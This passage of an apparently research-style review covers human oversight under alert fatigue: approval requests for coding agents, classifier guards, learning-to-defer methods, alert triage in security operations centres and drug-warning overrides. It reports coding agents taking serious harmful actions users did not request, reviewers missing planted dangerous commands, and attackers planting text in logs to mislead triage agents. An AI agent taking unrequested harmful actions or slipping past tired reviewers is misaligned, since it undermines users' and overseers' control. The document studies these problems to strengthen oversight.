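Anthropic also reports that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like approval fatigue. But each tester received only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random, and the testers who got through more than 50 requests may already have been the quickest to click.

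There is also reason to expect programmers to do better on their own projects, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers cannot tell how many failed to recognise the danger and how many saw something odd but were reluctant to interrupt. The company that ran the study also sells the product that did well in it. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch such commands several times as often and still miss about half of them.

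Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

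### How developers decide what to check

An approval request is only one point where a programmer can catch a mistake. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers grouped the answers into themes over three rounds of analysis.

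They found four kinds of oversight. Developers configured the agent in advance, for instance by listing things it must never delete. They planned the task with it, and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched it work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. The researchers suspect that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary. Developers put more effort into reviewing the result, and used four shortcuts to get through it:

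- Some developers checked the agent's plan closely and then assumed that the agent had followed it.
- Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several added that this depended on the tests being good, which is awkward when the agent has written them.
- Developers skimmed summaries, lists of changed functions or diagrams for anything that looked wrong.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

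Trusting an agent in unfamiliar territory is probably the most dangerous of these, because the developer is least able to notice errors there. One participant gave the same request to two agents and was reassured when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and stacking one monitor on another has the same limitation. Relying on the plan is also hard to reconcile with participants' reports that agents sometimes went off on a tangent or forgot an earlier technical decision within hours.

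Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these developers were not lazy. Agents produce more code than anybody can read closely, and each correction may change other parts of it, so the developer has to review it all again. Scrutiny also varied with the stakes. A developer working on a large existing system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This seems a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on knowing in advance which work matters.

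Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the study recruited heavy users at well-funded firms. Interviews can reveal a shortcut but not how many faults it lets through.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If people get worse at answering approval requests as the requests pile up, sending more could make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out when this would happen under a simple assumption about fatigue.

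Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and deliberately chose many hard ones. Some were ambiguous, such as installing a software package. Others looked alarming but were harmless, or hid a destructive command inside encoded text. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It sent every action at or above a threshold to a reviewer and allowed the rest. Mistakes had these costs:

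| Correct label | Guard allows the action | Guard sends it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With a perfect reviewer, penalties like these favour asking about almost every action. Suppose an action is either safe or should be blocked, and the chance that it should be blocked is b. Allowing it carries an average penalty of 50b, and asking carries a penalty of 1, so asking is better whenever b is above 2%. The guard could not identify many actions with a chance below 2%. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send nearly every safe one to the reviewer too.

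Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the load (how many reviews the person has done) and on a capacity, C:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

With a capacity of C = 25, the first 25 reviews are perfectly reliable. Each later review is two percentage points less reliable than the one before, until reliability reaches its floor of 0.20 at the 65th review. The 40th review, for example, is 15 past capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

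| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions means 80 reviews instead of 125. The guard allows the other 45 actions, a few of which are dangerous, but the 80 still under review move up the queue. A dangerous action that would have been reviewed 100th, with a 20% chance of being caught, might now be reviewed 60th, with a 30% chance. Overall, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through instead of about 47. The same policy would also make it harder to overwhelm the reviewer deliberately.

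At the best escalation rate, the reviewer still gets more than three times as many actions as they can review perfectly. Escalating beyond that capacity can help because a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is more useful than a guard that lets all five through. The order of reviews also matters. By the same formula, a reviewer who received all 125 actions with the 83 dangerous ones first would miss about 37% of those 83, fewer than at the best escalation rate, though no real guard could sort them so well.

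Turan assumed that fatigue makes reviewers less reliable as their workload grows, and tested no people. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that reviewing everything can be worse than reviewing less, and Turan presents the finding as a consequence of the model. The 125 labels were also one person's judgement. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If real reviewers differ as much, choosing a threshold partly means choosing how much risk to accept, which better measurement won't settle.

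Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the model overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform. It sets their detection rate at 100% initially and never below 20%, while the testers caught about 17% early in a session. The commands and working conditions were different, so the 17% figure does not transfer directly to the formula. But if fresh programmers perform anywhere near that level, fewer requests alone will not make them reliable, because a lighter load can at best restore their initial performance.

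### Learning when to defer to a person

Turan's guard uses one threshold throughout. Learning to defer is a more flexible approach that trains a model to decide which cases to settle itself and which to hand to a person. Turan draws on two versions, one that accounts for fatigue and another for cost and capacity.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a method for deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each case. Earlier methods treated a person as equally accurate all day. FALCON's decision depends on both the current case and how many cases the person has already been given. A hard case might go to the person in the morning, while a similar one at the end of a long session stays with the AI.

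The simulated person warms up before tiring. If n is the number of cases the person has done, accuracy follows one formula up to a peak and another after it:

before the peak: start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²

after the peak: base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k(n − n_mid)])

Here n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n_mid marks the middle of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after five cases. It then falls towards a base of 70%, reaching about 85% by the 38th case and 73% by the 60th. The warm-up implies that a programmer who almost never gets an approval request may answer it less accurately than they could after some practice. Turan's reviewer has no warm-up and starts at peak accuracy.

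FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions and earns a reward for each correct final answer, whoever gave it. The designer also sets a range for the person's share of the work, such as 55% to 65%. Whenever the share leaves that range, training increases a penalty until the share returns. Training this way lets FALCON plan ahead, because it can learn that using the person's attention on an easy case now will make a hard one more difficult later.

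On four image datasets, FALCON's average accuracy across different divisions of labour was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. On one dataset, the advantage grew to about five points when people tired quickly and each method had been trained on that fatigue pattern. It shrank to less than one point when people stayed accurate.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues took the fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but a program still generated the answers. The simulated errors depend only on workload, so a tired simulated person is as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. Every case adds the same amount of fatigue, and nobody recovers until the next session. In practice, a programmer needs more effort to judge a ten-line script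 than a command that lists files, and a break may help them recover.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, the method that accounts for the seriousness of mistakes and each person's capacity when distributing cases among a team. One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision on a case would be right, and another estimates the same for each person on the team. The second can learn from ordinary records, in which only one person has judged each case. Training weights serious mistakes more heavily. A solver then assigns the whole day's cases together to maximise the total chance of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit.

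Without the daily limit, the most accurate analyst would get every case. Considering the cases together lets the solver save that analyst for the ones the others are likely to get wrong. For example, suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on either of two cases, while Ben would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If each can take only one, Ana should get the second, because Ben is much more likely to get that one wrong.

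Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main set-up, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average over six scenarios, but in one it did no better than random assignment. Each simulated analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first, up to a fixed limit. Alves and colleagues also note that a strong analyst who receives the hardest cases may appear to be getting worse. They suggest giving everyone some random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply new training data.

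DeCCaF has little to distribute when a single programmer works with one agent. It would be more useful to a company whose agents send requests to a shared team, provided the requests can wait to be assigned in batches. FALCON fits the single programmer better, but it needs a fatigue curve that nobody has yet measured for approval requests.

### Choosing which requests reach a person

Turan's costs give a way to include the reviewer's weakness in the choice. For an action that is either safe or should be blocked, asking a reviewer with reliability r is cheaper than allowing the action when

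b > 1 / (1 + 49r)

For a perfect reviewer, this threshold is 2%, as before. It rises to about 9% when r is 0.20, the model's floor, and to about 13% when r is 13.6%, the figure for Anthropic's testers. It should be higher still if each request makes the person worse at reviewing the next. An organisation could estimate r for its own staff by planting known bad requests at different points in a session. Until it does, any escalation rate is partly a guess, and it is safer to reduce the number of requests in ways that do not depend on a fatigue curve.

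Batching replaces many small requests with one larger decision. The agent's plan is an obvious choice for that decision, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage with plans, though a rejected plan may just be one that the user disliked. Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent keeps to it, although developers tend to assume that it will. The agent's later actions must still be checked against what the user agreed to. Reviewing a batch of actions afterwards works for code edits but comes too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

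Fixed rules for reversible actions remove approval requests altogether. They need few resources, are predictable, and work as well on the thousandth action as on the first. Auto mode, for example, allows edits inside the project folder without a check. This relies on somebody reviewing the changes before the code is used, because an edit that is easy to undo can still do harm once the code is running. The main difficulty is that it is not always clear from a command's wording whether its effects are reversible. Resetting a project to its last saved version destroys any unsaved work but is otherwise harmless, so Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current state before such commands. People also tend to broaden rules for convenience. Auto mode suspends users' rules that would let an agent run any program.

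A short list of actions that always go to a person suits cases where a mistake would be severe and permanent. It might include deleting production data, granting administrator access and publishing anything outside the company. Even a good classifier should not make the final decision on these, given a miss rate of 17% on overeager actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode refuses to send data outside the company, rather than asking for approval. A user who wants to send it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

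The three methods work best in combination. Fixed rules can clear the harmless majority of requests, and a classifier can judge the ambiguous ones against a plan that the user has approved. The short list should override both, so that neither can let a listed action through. The list needs an owner to keep it short, because each new incident gives a reason to add an item and hardly anything prompts a removal. Without one, it will slowly grow until it produces as many requests as before. Constant approvals alone don't justify removing an item, since the dangerous case may not have come up yet. A planted request would show whether anybody is still reading the requests.

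## Ranking alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack, usually around the clock. Its analysts had too many alerts long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent. Unlike approval requests, most security alerts can wait in a queue, so the centre can choose which to read first. It can also close some without showing them to an analyst, which saves the most time but makes mistakes hard to find.

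### From alert to investigation

Maria pays a company's suppliers. At 02:10, somebody signs in to her account from a country where she has never signed in, and a detection rule raises an alert.

Software first filters the alerts, dropping duplicates and closing those that match a known harmless pattern. It would have closed Maria's alert if the connection had come through the company's own private network, but the connection had not.

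Next, the software groups the alert with others that involve the same account. At 02:14 someone set Maria's mailbox to forward her messages to an outside address, and at 02:20 the account downloaded 400 invoices. Each event could be innocent, but together they suggest a stolen password. The analyst sees one case instead of three separate alerts.

The software then ranks the case against everything else in the queue. When its turn comes, a first-tier analyst checks, for instance, whether Maria is travelling and whether the person signing in passed a second identity check. The analyst closes the case as harmless or escalates it to the second tier, whose staff lock the account and find out what the intruder took. A third tier searches for threats without waiting for alerts.

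*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and analyses 87 of them in detail. Eleven of these concern filtering, mostly with classifiers that learn from analysts' past decisions or detectors that look for unusual alerts. Thirty concern grouping, often with graphs that connect files, programs and users. Twenty-six cover ranking, with methods from simple risk scores to reinforcement learning, and the other twenty use language models to explain alerts or gather evidence. Some commercial products combine grouping and ranking by adding up risk points for each user or machine and raising an alert only when the total passes a threshold. Their vendors report large reductions in alert volume, but there is little independent evaluation.

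The simplest way to rank alerts is by the severity label that the detection tool gives each one. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts tend to skim by severity and suppress whole classes of alerts, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. The labels also describe the kind of event but not where it happened, so a "high" alert on a spare test machine may matter less than a "medium" one on the payroll server.

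### Which alert to read first

A better rule weighs the chance that an alert is real, the harm that a prompt response would prevent and the time needed to review it:

priority = (probability that the alert is real × harm averted by acting now) / review minutes

The result is the harm that a minute of the analyst's time can be expected to prevent. The four alerts below are invented.

| Alert | Probability real | Harm averted by acting now | Review time | Priority |
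|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator signs in from a new country | 10% | $200,000 | 10 min | $2,000 per minute |
| Unusual upload from a finance server | 30% | $60,000 | 30 min | $600 per minute |
| Password guessing against a customer website | 60% | $1,000 | 2 min | $300 per minute |
| Malware that antivirus software has already isolated | 90% | $500 | 5 min | $90 per minute |

The administrator's sign-in is probably harmless, but it should come first because an intruder with that account could do enormous damage within the hour. The upload comes after the sign-in because it has nearly the same expected harm ($18,000 against $20,000) but takes three times as long to check. The malware is almost certainly real, but it comes last because the antivirus software has contained it, so leaving it until the afternoon adds very little harm.

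The order depends on rough estimates. If the administrator's alert had a 2% chance of being real, its priority would fall to $400 per minute, below the upload's. Few organisations could defend a figure like $200,000 in detail, but the amounts only need to be right relative to each other. Ranking also requires some knowledge of what each machine and account is for. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that organisations without an inventory of their machines are unlikely to gain much from advanced ranking.

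### Precision and recall within a review budget

The quality of a ranking depends on how far down the list the analysts can get. If a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real, and has time to review 100, a ranking that puts 12 of the real alerts in the first 100 has

precision within the budget = 12 / 100 = 12%

recall within the budget = 12 / 20 = 60%

If analysts can review only 100 of 1,000 alerts, and 20 of the 1,000 are real, a random order would find about two of the real ones. Precision, the share of reviewed alerts that are real, would be 2%. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of real alerts that analysts review, and it would be 10%. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 20%, because there are only 20 real alerts to find. Low precision may therefore be close to the best possible, so recall is the better guide to the quality of a ranking.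 If some alerts take much longer to review than others, the review budget should be set in minutes instead of number of alerts.

*CT0* (2026) tested rankings on 1.59 million alerts from a public dataset of simulated attacks, combined into 47,064 groups, with time to review a quarter of the groups. A trained model's ranking placed only 6.0% of the attack-related groups in that quarter, much worse than the 25% or so expected from a random order. Putting the groups with the most alerts first placed 42.4% there. The model had seen only the type of alert and a rough count, so the result is weak evidence about models with more information. It does show why every test of a ranking needs a simple rule for comparison.

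A comparison model in the same test kept 5.7% of the attack groups, but these still included alerts from 21 of the 48 attack stages in the data. An analyst can discover an attack that sets off 500 alerts by reading one of them. Evaluations should therefore measure recall for attacks as well as for alerts, because a system that misses the other 499 may otherwise look worse than it is.

### Few methods have faced a live queue

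Only nine of the 87 studies that Ndichu and colleagues analysed used real alert data or a working centre. Another 65 used public benchmarks, and 13 relied on simulations or very limited data. Two of the 26 ranking studies had evidence from real operations. One of the nine measured the problem without trying to solve it. It found that about 0.01% of daily alerts at a large centre were linked to true attacks, the same prevalence as at the imaginary company whose monitor produced 1,000 false alarms a day.

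Public datasets are poorly suited to research on alert ranking. About two thirds of the filtering studies used two datasets that record network connections rather than alerts. Labels usually show whether an event was part of an attack, not what an analyst decided to do about it. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that combined analysts' decisions, details of their investigations and a long enough period to show how both change. They also warn about tests that train a model on events that happened after the ones it has to predict. Only one core study tested its method in more than one environment, and hardly any published a failure. Ndichu and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the reported results as upper limits.

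*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a system starts with a single alert and must search a live store of logs for evidence. An earlier benchmark supplied a preselected file of network traffic. The newer test is harder and more realistic because much of an analyst's investigation consists of working out where to look, though the attacks are still recordings.

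### AACT: learning from analysts' past decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation. The security company Sophos uses it in a centre that serves many customers.

AACT bases its predictions mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts. For each new alert, it calculates how often they investigated alerts of the same type over the last day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers. It does the same for the accounts and machines involved. It also considers how long ago that type of alert last appeared. If analysts have investigated eight of the ten alerts about an account in the last day, the next one has a daily rate of 0.8, even if the account had never caused trouble before. The system can therefore react within minutes without retraining.

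A model made of many small decision trees turns this information into a score from 0 to 1. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest for the analysts.

The company's data covered 1,202,868 alerts over six months. Analysts had put 161,886 of them, or 13%, into 30,194 investigations. This share is far above one in 10,000, partly because other software had already removed duplicates and known noise, and partly because an alert can deserve an investigation without belonging to an attack. Turcotte and colleagues excluded the alerts that AACT had already closed, which left 474,034. They trained the model on earlier alerts and tested it on later ones. About 93% of the time, the model gave a randomly chosen alert that analysts had investigated a higher score than a randomly chosen one they had dismissed. With the right threshold, AACT could close 34% of the alerts while wrongly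 closing 1.5% of those that deserved an investigation.

The researchers also used the public dataset behind the *CT0* result to compare AACT with two other methods. One was a simple rule based on how often each type of alert had turned out to be malicious. The other, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of alerts so that an analyst can label many at once.

| Method | Alerts removed from the queue | Malicious alerts missed |
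|---|---|---|
| AACT | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| Past rate for each type | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| DeepCASE | 89.7% | 33.0% |

The simple rule does nearly as well as AACT, which suggests that most of the useful information in this dataset lies in the history of each alert type. The table understates DeepCASE's performance because it counts the malicious alerts that DeepCASE did not score as missed, although in practice they would go to a person. DeepCASE caught 93.2% of the malicious alerts it scored. Three quarters of the alerts it did not score were malicious, which is a good reason to show people any alert the software does not recognise.

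In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. Its estimated miss rate was 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. If the share of alerts that deserved investigation was the same as in the earlier data, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts in total. For all but two of the known misses, the underlying event had also produced other alerts.

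These are the most persuasive results of the three systems because they come from a working centre at full volume, though they also come from the company that runs the system. They measure how often AACT agrees with analysts, not how often it is correct. If tired analysts habitually dismiss a certain kind of attack, AACT will learn to dismiss it too, and the miss rate will not include those attacks.

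### L2DHF: learning when to ask an analyst

AACT closes an alert when it predicts with high confidence that an analyst would close it. Learning to defer, introduced above for coding agents, more directly trains the decision to involve a person. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called L2DHF that keeps learning from analysts while in use.

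Four classifiers first vote on an alert's priority, on a five-level scale from normal to critical. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that judgement. Otherwise, a reinforcement-learning agent either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to an analyst. The system stores the analyst's answer for later use and bases the agent's reward on it.

Deferring an alert whose priority was already right costs the agent 5 points. Deferring one whose priority was wrong earns 9 points if the alert proves critical, and progressively less at lower levels, down to 1 point if it proves harmless. Accepting a priority earns nothing, whether it was right or wrong. If e is the chance that the priority is wrong, and the alert would then prove critical, deferring has a positive expected reward when

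9e − 5(1 − e) > 0, which means e > 36%

For an alert that would prove harmless, e has to exceed 83% if only the immediate reward is counted, though the agent also gives some weight to later ones. The rewards thus direct the analyst's time towards mistakes that could hide an attack.

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work, with alerts from two public datasets arriving at an average of 400 an hour. A single simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews and took between 1 and 4.5 minutes per alert. The simulated analyst always gave the correct answer, unlike the reviewer in Turan's model, who tires. The baselines included the classifiers alone and a fixed rule that deferred an alert to the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

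On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, L2DHF gave the right priority to 97.7% of critical alerts, against 86.4% for the fixed rule and 84.1% for the classifiers alone. On CICIDS2017, its accuracy was 100%, against 60.0% for the fixed rule and 62.4% for the classifiers. However, the 100% covers only the 348 critical alerts that the agent processed before the analyst's time ran out. The classifiers alone prioritised the other 205, with an accuracy of 62.4%, so the figure for all critical alerts is about 86%, which is still much higher than the fixed rule's 60.0%.

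On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF's deferrals fell 37% over time, from an average of 16 alerts an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. The paper at one point describes this as a reduction compared with the other methods, but the fixed rule deferred fewer alerts on this dataset, with lower accuracy. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF deferred about 13 alerts an hour throughout, against 16 for the fixed rule.

Some of the fall may come from reusing stored answers, which spares the analyst from judging the same alert twice. UNSW-NB15 was also unusually easy in that the classifiers correctly identified every harmless alert. These made up 89% of the total, so the researchers did not send them to the agent. In a working centre, harmless alerts that look suspicious are the main problem. The 37% fall shows that the method can learn to consult the analyst less often, but it is not a forecast of how much work an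 analyst would save.

Real analysts also make mistakes, and L2DHF would store a wrong answer and apply it to every later identical alert. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts confirm each answer before storing it, or auditing the store regularly.

### CORTEX: dividing triage among language-model agents

AACT and L2DHF assess an alert using only the information they already have. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses several language-model agents to gather more, as a human analyst would. One agent decides what kind of investigation the alert needs. Specialised agents then query logs and user records according to set criteria. One of them, for example, looks for sign-ins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. Another agent weighs the evidence and writes a report with a verdict, while an orchestrating agent manages the sequence. If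 any specialist finds grounds to escalate, the whole system escalates, so either the unusual sign-in or the downloaded invoices could be enough to escalate the alert on Maria's account.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on several thousand recorded investigations from working centres. They compared it with a single language model that saw only the alert and with one that could use the same tools.

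| System | F1, alerts needing action | False-alarm rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, alert only | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 s |
| Single model with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 s |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The main results leave out recall, the share of alerts needing action that a system catches, which a centre would most want to know. It can be calculated from the false-alarm rate and the F1 scores for both groups of alerts (CORTEX scored 0.86 on those needing no action). CORTEX's recall comes to about 78%, against about 69% for the single model with tools. CORTEX also raised fewer false alarms, but it still missed more than a fifth of the alerts that needed action.

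By the same arithmetic, about 39% of the alerts in the test needed action. In a centre where only 1% did, CORTEX's precision would fall from about 78% to 5%, even if its hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work. CORTEX used nearly six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as the single model with tools, and more than twice as many tool calls. A single model that investigated for as long might close part of the gap. CORTEX takes 152 seconds per alert, so a centre with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 18 copies running at once. It makes more sense to reserve such investigations for alerts that a filter that uses less computation cannot settle.

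CORTEX was tested on stored investigations, not in live use. The paper warns that the system may perform worse on unfamiliar alerts, and that attackers could plant text in the logs to mislead the agents. Language models have improved a good deal since 2025, so the scores will become outdated sooner than these concerns. A year later, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* still concluded that no automated approach had reliably kept both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations low.

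The evidence from live use of language models concerns more modest tasks. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The analysts most often used it to understand or write commands (31%), and generally to make sense of evidence rather than to decide serious cases. In a Microsoft trial with 149 novices, an assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate, but Microsoft was testing its own product and the participants knew whether they had it.

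An agent's instructions can also go out of date. *REFINE* (2026) argues that triage depends on a company's own priorities and tolerance for risk, which change too quickly for fixed rules. Its agents follow written guidance, which the system revises when analysts' final decisions diverge from it. The system was tested on four kinds of alert in a real industrial centre. Like AACT and L2DHF, it needs people to keep making decisions it can learn from.

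### Alerts that nobody sees

The main objection to these systems is that they learn from human decisions while reducing the number of decisions humans make. When the software closes an alert, no human labels it, so the software gets no feedback if closing it was a mistake.

If a type of sign-in alert has been harmless for a year and analysts have always dismissed it, the system may learn to close it automatically. If attackers then find a way to exploit that kind of sign-in, the system may keep closing the alerts based on analysts' past decisions. Analysts might have noticed the attack after the first few alerts if they had still been reading them. The centre's figures would still look excellent, with a shorter queue and no known misses.

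Both systems lack feedback on alerts that analysts do not review. When AACT has no recent human decisions about a type of alert, it sets the rate of investigation to zero, the same as for a type that analysts have seen and always dismissed. Other information, such as the time since the type last appeared, may help the model tell the two apart, but it does not show what an analyst would have decided. L2DHF's agent receives a reward of zero whether it accepts a correct priority or a disastrously wrong one, so it learns only about the mistakes it sends to an analyst.

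Turcotte and colleagues remove automatically closed alerts from AACT's training data. This keeps the model from being trained on its own decisions, but human decisions on those alerts are still missing. An attacker who works out which alerts a centre closes automatically can also exploit this gap by trying to trigger only those.

### Auditing the closed alerts

The remedy is to have people review a random sample of the alerts that the system would have closed. OpenAI samples a random 5% of unflagged traffic for a similar purpose, though another model checks that sample first. Random selection matters because analysts who chose for themselves would probably look where they already expected trouble. It also prevents attackers from predicting which alerts will be reviewed.

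At Sophos, the audit gives each type of alert an equal share of the sample, so rare types get some attention, but the results then need weighting. For example, a system might close 99,000 alerts of a common type, of which 0.1% are real, and 1,000 of a rare type, of which 10% are real. An audit of 150 from each would find about 15 misses in 300, or 5%. The true rate is (99 + 100) / 100,000, or about 0.2%. The unweighted figure would cause needless alarm about the system as a whole, although the rare type's 10% rate is a good reason to stop closing those alerts.

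An audit that finds nothing wrong is harder to interpret. If u is the true share of closed alerts that are real, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest u that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound, which is where the 3/n limit used earlier for OpenAI's monitor comes from:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 alerts, this comes to about 1%. Whether that is good enough depends on how many alerts the system closes. AACT closed 61% of alerts, which would be 6,100 a day at a centre that receives 10,000.

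| Alerts audited, no misses found | Upper 95% bound | Misses per day at that bound | Review time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 61 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.6 | 1,000 hours |

An audit of 300 alerts that finds no misses is therefore compatible with 61 missed alerts every day. If analysts find 390 real alerts among the 3,900 they see, recall could be as low as 390 / (390 + 61), or 86%. One miss in the sample would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

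When real alerts are very rare, a centre learns almost nothing from a small audit. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a program that automatically closed every alert would still pass an audit of 300 about 97% of the time. The audit has to be much larger or concentrate on the alerts where a miss would be most likely or most harmful. A centre might sample heavily among alerts that scored just below the threshold and those involving administrators' accounts, and lightly elsewhere, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also build up a large sample gradually. Auditing 100 alerts a day would take a little over three hours daily and cover 3,000 in a month. A problem that began last week would barely show in the total, but breaking down the results by week and by type of alert would reveal it sooner.

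The audit also depends on the people who do it. An analyst who knows that the software has already judged an alert harmless may tend to agree, so audited alerts should appear unmarked in the ordinary queue. Analysts will still miss some real alerts. If they recognise 80% of them, the bound after a clean audit of 300 alerts rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Planting known attacks in the same queue would help to estimate the share that analysts recognise.

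For some alerts, no affordable audit can put a low enough bound on the rate of missed alerts. If missing a single alert about a domain administrator's account could let an attacker take over the company's whole network, having a person read every such alert is cheaper than proving that the software can safely close them.

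## Drug and sepsis warnings in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe on a computer, like programmers using a coding agent, see warnings in the middle of other work and can dismiss them with a click or two. Hospitals have logged these dismissals for more than twenty years, and researchers have checked patients' records to find out which were mistakes.

### How a drug warning interrupts a doctor

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor selects the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. The prescribing software checks each new drug against those the patient already takes, finds the pair in a database of known interactions and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel one of the drugs or override the warning and prescribe both.

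A doctor may be right to override a drug warning, for example because they plan extra blood tests or because the patient has taken the same two drugs together before without trouble. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that these are the two most common reasons doctors give. Doctors in those studies overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings, and expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

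The override rate alone, like the approval rate for coding agents, is a poor measure of safety. If two doctors each receive 100 warnings, ten of which need action, and each overrides 90, one may have accepted all ten that needed action while the other overrode them all.

### Justified overrides and missed dangers

Researchers have to read patients' charts to tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. HealthLeaders describes a study of 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where 81.6% proved appropriate. The roughly 450 inappropriate overrides were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode most often. Even in this group, 68% were appropriate, but some of the rest exposed patients to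 heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Warnings labelled as severe may not be useful. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) reports that pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the warnings were about one combination of two types of anti-clotting drug. Many warnings were false alarms because the software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and did not account for details of the individual patient.

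Whether an override is judged appropriate depends heavily on who judges it. Poly and colleagues list two studies of intensive care units, from 2016 and 2017, that judged 0% and 82% of overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed closely, so most of that gap probably comes from different criteria or different selections of warnings. A hospital comparing its own figure with a published one would need to use the same criteria.

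### Overload or desensitisation

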